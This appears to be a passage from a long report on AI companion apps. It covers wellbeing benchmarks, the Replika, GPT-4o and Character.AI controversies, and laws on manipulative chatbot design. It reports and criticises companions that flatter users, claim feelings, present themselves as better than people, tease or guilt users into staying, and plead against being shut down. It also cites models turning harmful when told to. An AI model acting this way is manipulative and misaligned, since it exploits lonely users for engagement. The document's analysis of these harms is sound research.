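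A third group holds that some things, including friendship, are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. Many in this group think friendship has to be mutual. Aristotle argued that nobody can be friends with wine, because it doesn't love us back and it would be absurd to wish it well. Banks and Li cite a modern version, that machines can't be authentic friends because they lack subjectivity and take no interest in anyone. Mutual friendship also lets people matter to somebody else, whereas a user can be kind to an AI companion for years without making anyone's life better.

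*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) treats relationships with AI companions as one-sided by definition. Danaher, by contrast, thinks the shortcomings of machine friends are technical and that engineers may overcome them. He may be right, but that doesn't help someone deciding whether to subscribe to an app today.

A better reply to the reciprocity argument is that one-sided relationships can be worth having. Banks and Li point out that one party can provide companionship without receiving it. People also get comfort from talking to a dead parent or rereading a favourite novel, and few of us think they are making a mistake. The argument gives a good reason not to call the companion a friend in the full sense, but it doesn't show that the companion is worthless.

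### Can outsiders overrule the user?

Many users find this debate insulting. "We're lonely, not stupid," a user named Kay told Axios. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI regularly asks the companion about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and reports that "the transparency keeps me grounded" and makes the feelings stronger. Unlike people in an experience machine, these users know what the companion is and have decided that they like it.

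Outsiders' disapproval also harms users. A stranger asked one forum member whether they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot, and many members hide their relationships from family and friends. Ho and colleagues count shame among the pitfalls of romantic companions, but it comes from other people's reactions, so a company couldn't remove it by improving the product. Critics who treat every attached user as a victim probably add to that shame.

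Users have more authority on some questions than on others. Nobody is better placed to say whether a conversation was enjoyable, and only the user can say whether it fits the life they want. But users are much less able to judge how the companion affects them over time, because they can't compare their life with the one they would have had without it. People in the French trial found their daily AI conversations pleasant but became lonelier than the group that carried on as usual, a difference no participant could have discovered by introspection.

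A user can know that a companion is software without knowing how the company selects its replies. It would be paternalistic to tell contented users that their enjoyment doesn't count, but not to tell them what the company measures, or to object when it uses their enjoyment as proof that the product is good for them.

### Benchmarks meant to replace engagement

If time spent and ratings are poor measures of a good experience, developers need something else to aim for. Several groups have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test conversations used to score how a model treats people.

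In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) selected 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 posts on the forum r/ChatGPT that contained the word "companion". They identified 32 recurring themes, such as naming the AI, grief and preferring the AI to people. Three language models then wrote 368 test prompts covering 31 of these themes. In one prompt, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them.

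Another language model, Qwen-3, rates each reply on two sets of traits. The first set, reinforcing companionship, covers flattery, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation and presenting the AI as better than people. The second, maintaining boundaries, covers sending the user to other people, admitting professional limits, admitting the limits of software and refusing a human role.

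All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 favored companionship most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 often resisted being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries with users who disclosed grief or depression. It told one of these users, "It's completely okay to not be okay right now".

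Kaffee and colleagues find it worrying that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. But a good nurse might well say the same thing as Claude. The benchmark's scoring is based on the view that warmth towards a lonely person is risky unless it comes with a reminder or a referral. That view may be right, but the benchmark doesn't test it. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing it, and gives it only partial support, since the warmer versions increased separation distress but not loneliness.

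INTIMA also scores single replies from general-purpose models, whereas companionship develops over months. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses the benchmark with three AI judges instead of one and uses the majority rating. The judges gave three different answers in only 1.57% of judgements, compared with an expected 22% if each had picked "low", "medium" or "high" at random. Using three judges makes the scores less dependent on one model's quirks, but the judges all work from the same definitions and so share the same assumptions.

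HumaneBench, developed by Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, has a broader scope. In *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, Rumage (2025) describes a test of 15 models on 800 scenarios, with responses judged by eight principles that include respect for the user's attention, healthy relationships and long-term wellbeing. The developers ran every scenario three times, once with no special instructions, once with instructions to follow the principles, and once with instructions to disregard them.

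All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria when given no special instructions. Ten became actively harmful when told to disregard the principles, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. When a user asked Gemini 3 whether it had feelings, it replied that "with you, it's different" and asked whether they felt a spark too.

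The result is unsurprising, since models follow instructions, but it matters for companion apps because the company writes those instructions. A company that wanted a manipulative companion could have got one from most of these models just by asking.

On their event page, *Can AI Be Humane?*, the developers write that nearly every model struggles to respect users' attention. They suggest that this is because companies train models to maximise engagement, but that conclusion is less secure. The cause could equally be a habit of asking follow-up questions, which models can pick up from example answers.

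*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest of these tests. It combines 809 criteria from 26 sources, including HumaneBench. A language model plays a teenager or an adult for up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure, and another model judges the conversation. The ten recent models tested showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. On the criteria from HumaneBench, the figures were 64.4% and 34.0%.

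The models invited the user to continue or come back in all but one of the 60 test conversations for this criterion, a pass rate of 1.7%. Such a low score may reflect the criterion more than the models. "Tell me how the interview goes" invites the user back, but most people would think it kind. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in a more worrying way when it told a user who felt unheard by their sister that it was a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

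People disagree about these standards as well. Four or five outside experts judged the same conversations on four HumaneBench criteria, and pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. The AI judge matched the majority in 83% of cases, but some of those majorities may have been narrow. Andalib Samandari, one of HumaneBench's developers, told Rumage that the benchmark represents "our view on what being humane means" and that other cultures might want something different.

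Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measure how models behave, not how that behaviour affects people. If a model passes a test on dependence, that doesn't show that its users become less dependent. The conversations are also stress tests, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. The models were tested without the memory, characters and instructions that a companion app adds.

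ImpactBench reports separate scores for each kind of behaviour, along with the underlying criteria, so that people can apply their own priorities. It counts pet names as a failure, and the models avoided them in only 13.3% of tests. A parent choosing an app for a teenager may care a great deal about pet names, while an adult who signed up for a romantic companion would probably be disappointed by one that never used them.

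## What happens when a company changes, withdraws or sells the relationship?

Users can judge, and benchmarks can test, a companion only as it is today. The company that owns the software can change it overnight, retire it or sell it, and users have little say. The cases of Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI each show how such decisions can affect someone attached to a companion.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

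On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. As De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, the app's owner, Luka, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and, without telling users first, removed erotic role-play, a feature it sold to subscribers, for users of all ages in every country. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

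On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions, with erotic role-play restored. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who had joined later didn't get this option.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023 and using software to label their tone. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, but many of these were jokes, ironic remarks or fond memories of the old companion. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it barely changed over the same weeks of 2022.

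Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many people evidently reacted as customers who had lost something they paid for, though a grieving user may also want a refund. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 were about having lost the Replika altogether. People who post on these forums are probably among the most attached users, and reading one another's posts may have upset them further.

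The researchers then ran two experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 users) | Nothing changes | 8 |
| First | Nothing changes, but users can go back to the old version | 16 |
| First | The companion turns cold | 51 |
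| First | The companion turns cold, but users can go back to the old version | 39 |
| Second (302 users) | Nothing changes | 14 |
| Second | The companion understands emotions and context better | 21 |
| Second | The companion talks to over 8,000 other users at once and loves over 600 of them | 40 |

Participants mourned a companion that had turned cold less when they could go back to the earlier version, but still much more than they mourned one that hadn't changed. In the second experiment, people agreed that the companion in love with 600 others was technically more capable, but still mourned the old one. A company can therefore hurt users with an update its engineers consider an improvement. Participants only imagined these updates, though, and people may be poor at predicting their own grief.

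### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", as Lai (2026) reports in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

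Even between those dates, users who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it during the conversations they most wanted it for.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o. It later presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements over GPT-4o. The company thus saw part of what users missed about GPT-4o as a fault. It has since acknowledged that some people had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

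The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or creative projects (6% contained both). Most of the remaining posts fitted none of the study's categories. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

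Those figures make it hard to accept the interpretation in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) of the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Some people had lost a work tool, and others had lost both a tool and a companion. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the hashtag until March 2026 and also found mixed reasons. Users wrote about the bond they had formed, whether the replacement was good enough, and whether OpenAI had treated them reasonably.

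Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users minded, because people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts.

### Character.AI puts its users' chats up for sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company set out its plan to sell or license substantially all its assets, including what users had told their companions. The transaction would be "free and clear" of other parties' claims, so a buyer would not generally inherit the company's debts and legal disputes.

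In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character AI and its users' chats. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the attorneys general complained that the buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data.

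Character.AI's privacy policy had told users "we do not sell personal information", according to a statement by California's attorney general relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). A character posing as a therapist made a broader promise when consumer groups tested it, saying "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", as Jones (2026) quotes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already allowed it to transfer the data. Even if that is legally correct, users would have had to study the policy to know it, whereas the therapist character's promise appeared in the chat itself.

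The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The states had also set nine conditions for handling the data, but the draft contract the company offered bidders left out all of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

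Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the platform, offering $10 million. It had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and the company tried to keep its backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge insisted on disclosure and that the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

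Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), lists what the buyer would get: the brand, website, apps and AI models, along with users' accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data would not transfer. Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both around 31 December.

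Character.AI insists that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will keep the service running. The distinction matters to active users, since a companion without its chat history could no longer draw on their past conversations. But the buyer still receives users' personal disclosures, and the company promises "high safety and privacy standards" without specifying limits on how the buyer may use those disclosures. Excluding minors' accounts addresses part of the states' objection, although the transfer may still include accounts of children who gave a false age.

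The winning bid comes to about $1.70 per adult US account, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the models. The people who wrote the chats may consider them among the most private things they own.

### Relationships that don't end naturally

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) examines four potentially harmful traits in detail and another 14 briefly. For each of the four, it offers hypotheses for others to test about what causes the trait and how it might hurt people.

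One of the four traits is the lack of a natural endpoint. Human relationships end when people die, move away or want different things. An AI companion can stay available indefinitely, and a company that earns money from loyal users has little reason to end the relationship. The user has to end it, which can feel like abandoning someone. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had been avoiding their companion for a day because they worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it.

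Users are also vulnerable to "product sunsetting", in which a company may close the product or change it so much that users feel they have lost their companion. This problem is older than chatbots. Owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies in Japan after repair services ended, and players protested in 2013 when Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, a virtual pet game.

Together, these two traits mean a relationship may continue long after it stops being good for the user, then end suddenly because the company has run out of money.

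It's less clear that a missing endpoint is harmful in itself. Knox and colleagues grant that the end of a human relationship often causes great suffering, so an endless relationship with a chatbot may be no worse. They count a companion as harmful if the user would have been better off without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Almost any product with an avoidable flaw would count as harmful under the second comparison.

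The other two traits they examine are high attachment anxiety, which covers jealousy and pleas to stay, and a tendency to make users protective. They warn of an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to turn off an AI they care about even though they believe it is dangerous. The return of GPT-4o resembles a mild version of this, because users' affection helped to restore a model that its maker associated with unhealthy reliance. The comparison is imperfect because protesters who thought GPT-4o was good for them did not accept that it was dangerous.

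### What does distress prove?

The reactions to Replika's update and GPT-4o's removal are strong evidence that some users were attached, but not that either company had manipulated anyone. In another survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected that they would mourn permanently losing their Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favourite brand (47), but less than a pet (75). Grief for a pet isn't evidence that the pet manipulated its owner. Users might miss an honest, helpful companion that was easy to leave even more than a manipulative one.

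If users stay calm when a companion changes or disappears, that doesn't prove the company didn't manipulate them either. In the farewell experiments, the teaser worked on people who had talked to the companion for only five minutes and would hardly have mourned it.

To show that manipulation caused the distress, researchers would need to compare people who used different versions of a companion. The closest study is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the relationship-seeking versions caused more separation distress. The trial is evidence that design can increase distress, but not every definition of manipulation includes relationship-seeking.

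Distress also doesn't prove that the company was wrong to make the change. The update that left some Replika users heartbroken probably relieved those who had complained about unwanted sexual advances. If a model encourages unhealthy reliance, the people who rely on it most will suffer most when the company withdraws it, so their pain isn't a decisive reason to keep it.

The distress does show that a company's decisions can hurt people who have no practical way to protect themselves. That gives the company a reason to make even justified changes carefully. Luka sold lifetime subscriptions to Replika for $299.99, and buyers had good reason to expect that it wouldn't change their companion's personality without warning.

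### What could a company owe its users?

The simplest remedy is to give users advance notice. It probably wouldn't spare them much pain, since separation distress in the month-long trial rose most as the end approached. But many participants chose to stay and say goodbye, so users would probably value the chance to do so. Notice is hard to give when a regulator demands a quick change or the company runs out of money. The company would also have to stop the companion from pleading with users to prevent its shutdown, since this could make the notice period the most manipulative part of the relationship.

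**Keeping the old version** available helped in the imagined updates, and both Luka and OpenAI did it after protests. But it costs money, and it makes little sense when the old version is the problem. Luka compromised by restoring the feature only for existing users, which protected people who were already attached without encouraging newcomers to form the same bond.

**Export** would let users take the companion elsewhere. Knox and colleagues suggest common file formats, help with switching services, and a binding promise to release the code or hand the service to a steward if the company closes it. It is hard to decide what counts as the companion, because a user can save the chats, the memories and the character description, but another company's model will write different replies from them. According to Lai's summary of a study by Jaime Banks, when the app Soulmate shut down, some users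 tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services, while others felt the companion belonged to that app and grieved for it as dead.

Releasing the model would preserve more of the companion, but models are valuable property that a bankrupt company's creditors will want sold. If a company had withdrawn a model for safety reasons, releasing it would also defeat the purpose of the withdrawal. Even a simple export of chats has a commercial cost, because it helps users switch to a rival.

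Deleting a user's chat history protects their privacy, but it also erases what makes the companion theirs. The fairest rule may be to let active users choose, before a sale, whether to transfer, export or delete their data, and to delete the data of anyone who doesn't answer. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users worldwide but more than 21 million US accounts, so millions of those accounts must be dormant. Their owners gain nothing from uninterrupted service but still bear the privacy risk.

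Deleting chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of Character.AI's data and models until it knows how the company built the models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to use.

A failing company would have to pay for all of these duties when it has the least money. Character.AI was spending about $7 million a month on computing, so keeping every companion running for three more months would have cost about $21 million, or nearly two thirds of the winning bid. A website where users could only read and download their old chats would be far cheaper because it wouldn't need a model to generate new replies. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a closure plan at launch and suggest insurance to maintain the necessary infrastructure. Publishing the plan at launch also lets users read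 it before they become attached.

Companies could also design companions that sometimes end the relationship gently. Some Tamagotchi virtual pets grew up, found a partner and left, a happier ending for their owners than death. Knox and colleagues suggest that an AI companion could grow more independent or reach the end of its story. This might ease the guilt of leaving, but the company would still be scripting the companion's feelings to influence what the user does. An adult who wanted the relationship to continue could reasonably object, so it would be better to let users choose such an ending than to impose it.

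## What do the law and regulators forbid, and does it reach the commercial motive?

Few laws deal with what a company owes people who have grown attached to its product. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) comes closest. Since 1 October 2026, anyone selling an AI subscription in the state has had to tell customers in writing whether the seller can limit or remove features they pay for. Such a rule would have required Luka to tell Replika's subscribers that it could remove erotic role-play, but would not have prevented Luka from removing it.

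Most rules on AI companions concern disclosure that they are AI, suicide, and children. By June 2026, 11 US states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). These laws usually require a notice that the chatbot is AI and safeguards around self-harm for all users, and they add protections for minors, including limits on sexual content and manipulation. They offer very little protection to an adult whose companion begs them to stay.

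### Telling users that it is software

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice "that the user is not communicating with a human". The notice must appear when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the interaction continues.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell adults that its chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking it was. The company must always tell this to users it knows are minors, and must remind them every three hours to take a break.

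From 1 January 2027, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require companies to tell every user that a companion is AI, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. Companies will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement.

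The three-hour reminders will rarely appear. Character.AI's users average about two hours a day, so a typical user wouldn't see one even if they did all their chatting in one sitting.

A more basic objection is that users already know they are talking to a program. When Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, even though she knew it was a program. Figueroa tells this story and quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who writes that AI "can also be manipulative even if we know it is a simulation". In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had signed up to talk to an AI still felt sad when the conversations ended, which supports Solove's view.

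The notices cost little, and they may help small children, people who are losing touch with reality, and anyone talking to a character that insists it is a human therapist. But most users already know the companion is an AI. They are more likely to be wrong about why it keeps the conversation going, and none of these notices states that the company earns more if they stay.

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals and their procedures for handling suicidal users. The law limits the report to those items, so regulators won't learn from it how companies measure engagement or train their chatbots.

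Some products may escape these duties. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems that remember the user, keep up a personal dialogue and ask emotional questions unprompted. A company could try to avoid the law by having its companion wait for the user to raise emotional subjects. California's definition has no such requirement. It includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably covers ChatGPT too.

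### Crisis safeguards and children

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" that includes referring the user to a crisis service. California has a similar rule. From January 2027, Connecticut and Oregon also require the companion's next response to follow clinical best practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

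These rules can conflict with engagement, because a product built to hold a user's attention must send that user elsewhere. But they apply only in an emergency, so a companion could comply fully and still plead with the same user every night.

California's second law, SB 1119, does more to limit what companies can earn from young users. It restricts targeted advertising to minors and limits how long they may chat. It also requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and companies can be liable for failing to prevent emotional manipulation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

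A time limit addresses the commercial motive more directly than a list of forbidden phrases. Once a teenager has used up the day's allowance, a plea to stay can't earn the company any more advertising revenue that day. The plea could still bring the teenager back tomorrow, so the limit does less to reduce the incentive to retain users.

SB 1119 requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Companies that sell romance apps are unlikely to choose the second option, because they would lose the feature their customers pay for.

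### Manipulative design

California's SB 243 was meant to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots", according to the Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. An automated summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) describes a duty to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, but the enacted law contains no such duty. Washington and Oregon do restrict manipulative techniques, and Morgan Lewis warns businesses in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) that complying with California's law won't be enough in those states.

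| Law | In force | Operative words | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Everyone, if significant harm is likely |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | "manipulative engagement techniques" | Minors |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 January 2027 | "any manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction" | Minors |
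| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | "attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy" | Minors |

Washington lists eight techniques, and several match what auditors found in companion apps. They include simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, excessive praise meant to foster attachment, statements designed to discourage breaks, and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. Connecticut's list is almost identical.

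The two states differ on intent. Connecticut's rule covers techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a company whose chatbot learned guilt trips in training could argue that nobody intended them. Washington's covers techniques that "cause" the chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship. That wording suits software better, because a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that anyone planned the guilt trips.

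Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to naming the commercial motive. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against any system of rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time minors spend with the companion. Connecticut also mentions optimising engagement, but forbids only optimisation that disregards its other rules for minors, so a company there may still train its chatbot to hold a teenager's attention if it avoids the listed tactics.

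Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults by prohibiting manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Figueroa thinks Article 5 is a poor fit for AI companions because it depends on bad intent and a fixed idea of who is vulnerable. His point about vulnerability is fair, since a recently divorced man with a good income might fall outside every listed category. His point about intent seems overstated. The word "purposefully" does suggest intent, but the article covers practices with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble says the provider need not have intended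 the harm. The bigger obstacle is proving significant harm. The month-long trials found small or no average effects, so a regulator would probably have to build its case on individual users who had suffered badly.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products generally. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The proposal would not become law until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

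China's approach is the most direct. On 27 December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services, which cover adults as well as children. The draft would ban providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Services offering emotional companionship would have to give users an easy way to leave, not obstruct them when they try, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to uphold state security and "core socialist values", which would increase official control over what people can discuss with a companion.

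### Would any of these rules stop "one more thing"?

Suppose a 40-year-old tells an AI companion she is logging off, and it replies that it wants to say one more thing, though there is nothing in particular to add. In the farewell experiments, this teaser kept people in the conversation longer than any other tactic.

None of the US companion laws described here clearly forbids emotionally manipulating an adult user. New York's law and SB 243 have no rule about manipulation, and the other states' rules protect only minors. SB 1119 would help an adult only if the app had given all users the protections meant for minors.

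Oregon's rule on goodbyes might not protect even a child from a teaser meant to keep the user talking. The rule covers simulated distress, loneliness and abandonment, along with other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, but a teaser arouses curiosity. Washington and Connecticut ban statements designed to discourage breaks, and those bans would probably cover teasers. Legislators seem to have been thinking of emotional pleas to stay.

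General consumer law is more promising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which are claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A chatbot's false claim that it has something more to tell the user might qualify. The FTC would have to argue that whether to stay in a free chat for another minute or two is the kind of choice the law protects, and it has not yet brought such a case.

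That argument is easier to make in Europe. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers' "transactional decisions", and the Commission's 2021 guidance includes decisions to keep using a service, such as scrolling through a feed. Staying in a chat looks similar. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and no court has applied it to a companion's reply to a goodbye. Article 5 of the AI Act is less likely to apply, because one teaser doesn't cause significant harm.

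The Chinese draft most directly addresses companions that try to keep users from leaving. It would require providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, typing a keyword or doing something similar. If "I'm logging off" counts as asking to leave, the companion couldn't reply with a teaser to keep the user talking.

### Allegations, settlements and findings

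Regulators and private plaintiffs have started to act against companion companies, but few of their cases have led to a finding.

| Case | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and Luka, 2025 | Personal data and age checks on Replika | Finding by the regulator, with a €5 million fine |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, 2024–2026 | A Florida teenager's suicide | Settlement in principle, with no final ruling on the merits |
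| Kentucky v. Character Technologies, 2026 | Harm to children and misuse of their data | Allegations in the state's complaint |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika, 2025 | Deceptive marketing and emotional dependence | Allegations by advocacy groups |
| FTC inquiry, 2025 | Seven companies' companion chatbots | A study that accuses nobody |

Italy's fine followed the 2023 order that led Luka to remove erotic role-play. The data protection authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no working age checks when the authority first stepped in. It also opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. The fine is the firmest result in the table, but it was for failures in data handling and age checks and did not address whether Replika manipulated anyone.

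Figueroa argues that lawyers tend to treat every complaint about AI companions as a question of data protection, which reduces dependence and persuasion to matters of notice and consent. The legal scholar Pierre Dewitte, whom he cites, thinks data protection law can already handle most of the risks. The Italian case partly supports both views. The authority had the power to make Luka change its product within weeks, but a company with a valid legal basis and good age checks could have passed the same inspection while its chatbot pleaded with adults.

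American plaintiffs have also sued under wiretapping laws, some of which require everyone in a conversation to agree before a third party records it. Telling users that they are talking to AI, as SB 243 requires, doesn't count as that consent, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. These suits could make it riskier for companies to share chats with outside firms, though they could reduce the risk by adding another consent screen.

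The complaint to the FTC addresses the commercial motive most directly. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project accused Replika of misleading advertising and of a design that encourages dependence. They alleged that the chatbot prompted people to upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged moments. Store reviews collected by Namvarpour and colleagues make this allegation more plausible because they match it, but the FTC has not ruled on the complaint.

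In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run their companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they "monetize user engagement", how they approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The companies must answer, and their answers could show whether anyone there knew which replies kept people talking. But the FTC sent no order to the makers of Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, four of the five apps that gave manipulative farewells in the audit.

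Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026. The suit alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and that it broke the state's consumer and data protection laws. The company's bankruptcy may make any money award hard to collect.

The new laws differ in who can enforce them. People injured because a company broke California's SB 243 or Oregon's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Connecticut leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Private suits matter more where a regulator is short of staff, but a user delayed two minutes by a companion would struggle to show any injury.

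### Promotion inside the conversation

Advertising rules could address the commercial motive without requiring proof of psychological harm. Figueroa proposes banning undisclosed promotion inside conversations with AI companions. He argues that people approach a companion expecting care and so don't listen as they would to a salesperson. In one of his examples, a user confides that they feel unattractive, and the companion responds kindly, then recommends a beauty product. The user would be mistaken about the kind of conversation they were having even if every claim about the product were true.

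He finds support in existing law. A 2010 American statute restricts offers from a second company that appear after an online purchase, when customers think they have finished buying. In 1997, the FTC accused the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds of using a cartoon camel to sell cigarettes to children. The camel case gives him less support than it appears to, because the FTC dropped it without a ruling in 1999, after a wider tobacco settlement.

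Figueroa's strongest example is Europe's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 7 treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as misleading if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A paid recommendation presented as a friend's advice fits that description well, so Figueroa thinks European authorities could act now. In the United States, he wants the FTC to write a specific rule, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its power to win money for consumers in court. He also points out that the companion laws in California and New York don't cover such promotion, though he wrote before SB 1119, which restricts some advertising to minors.

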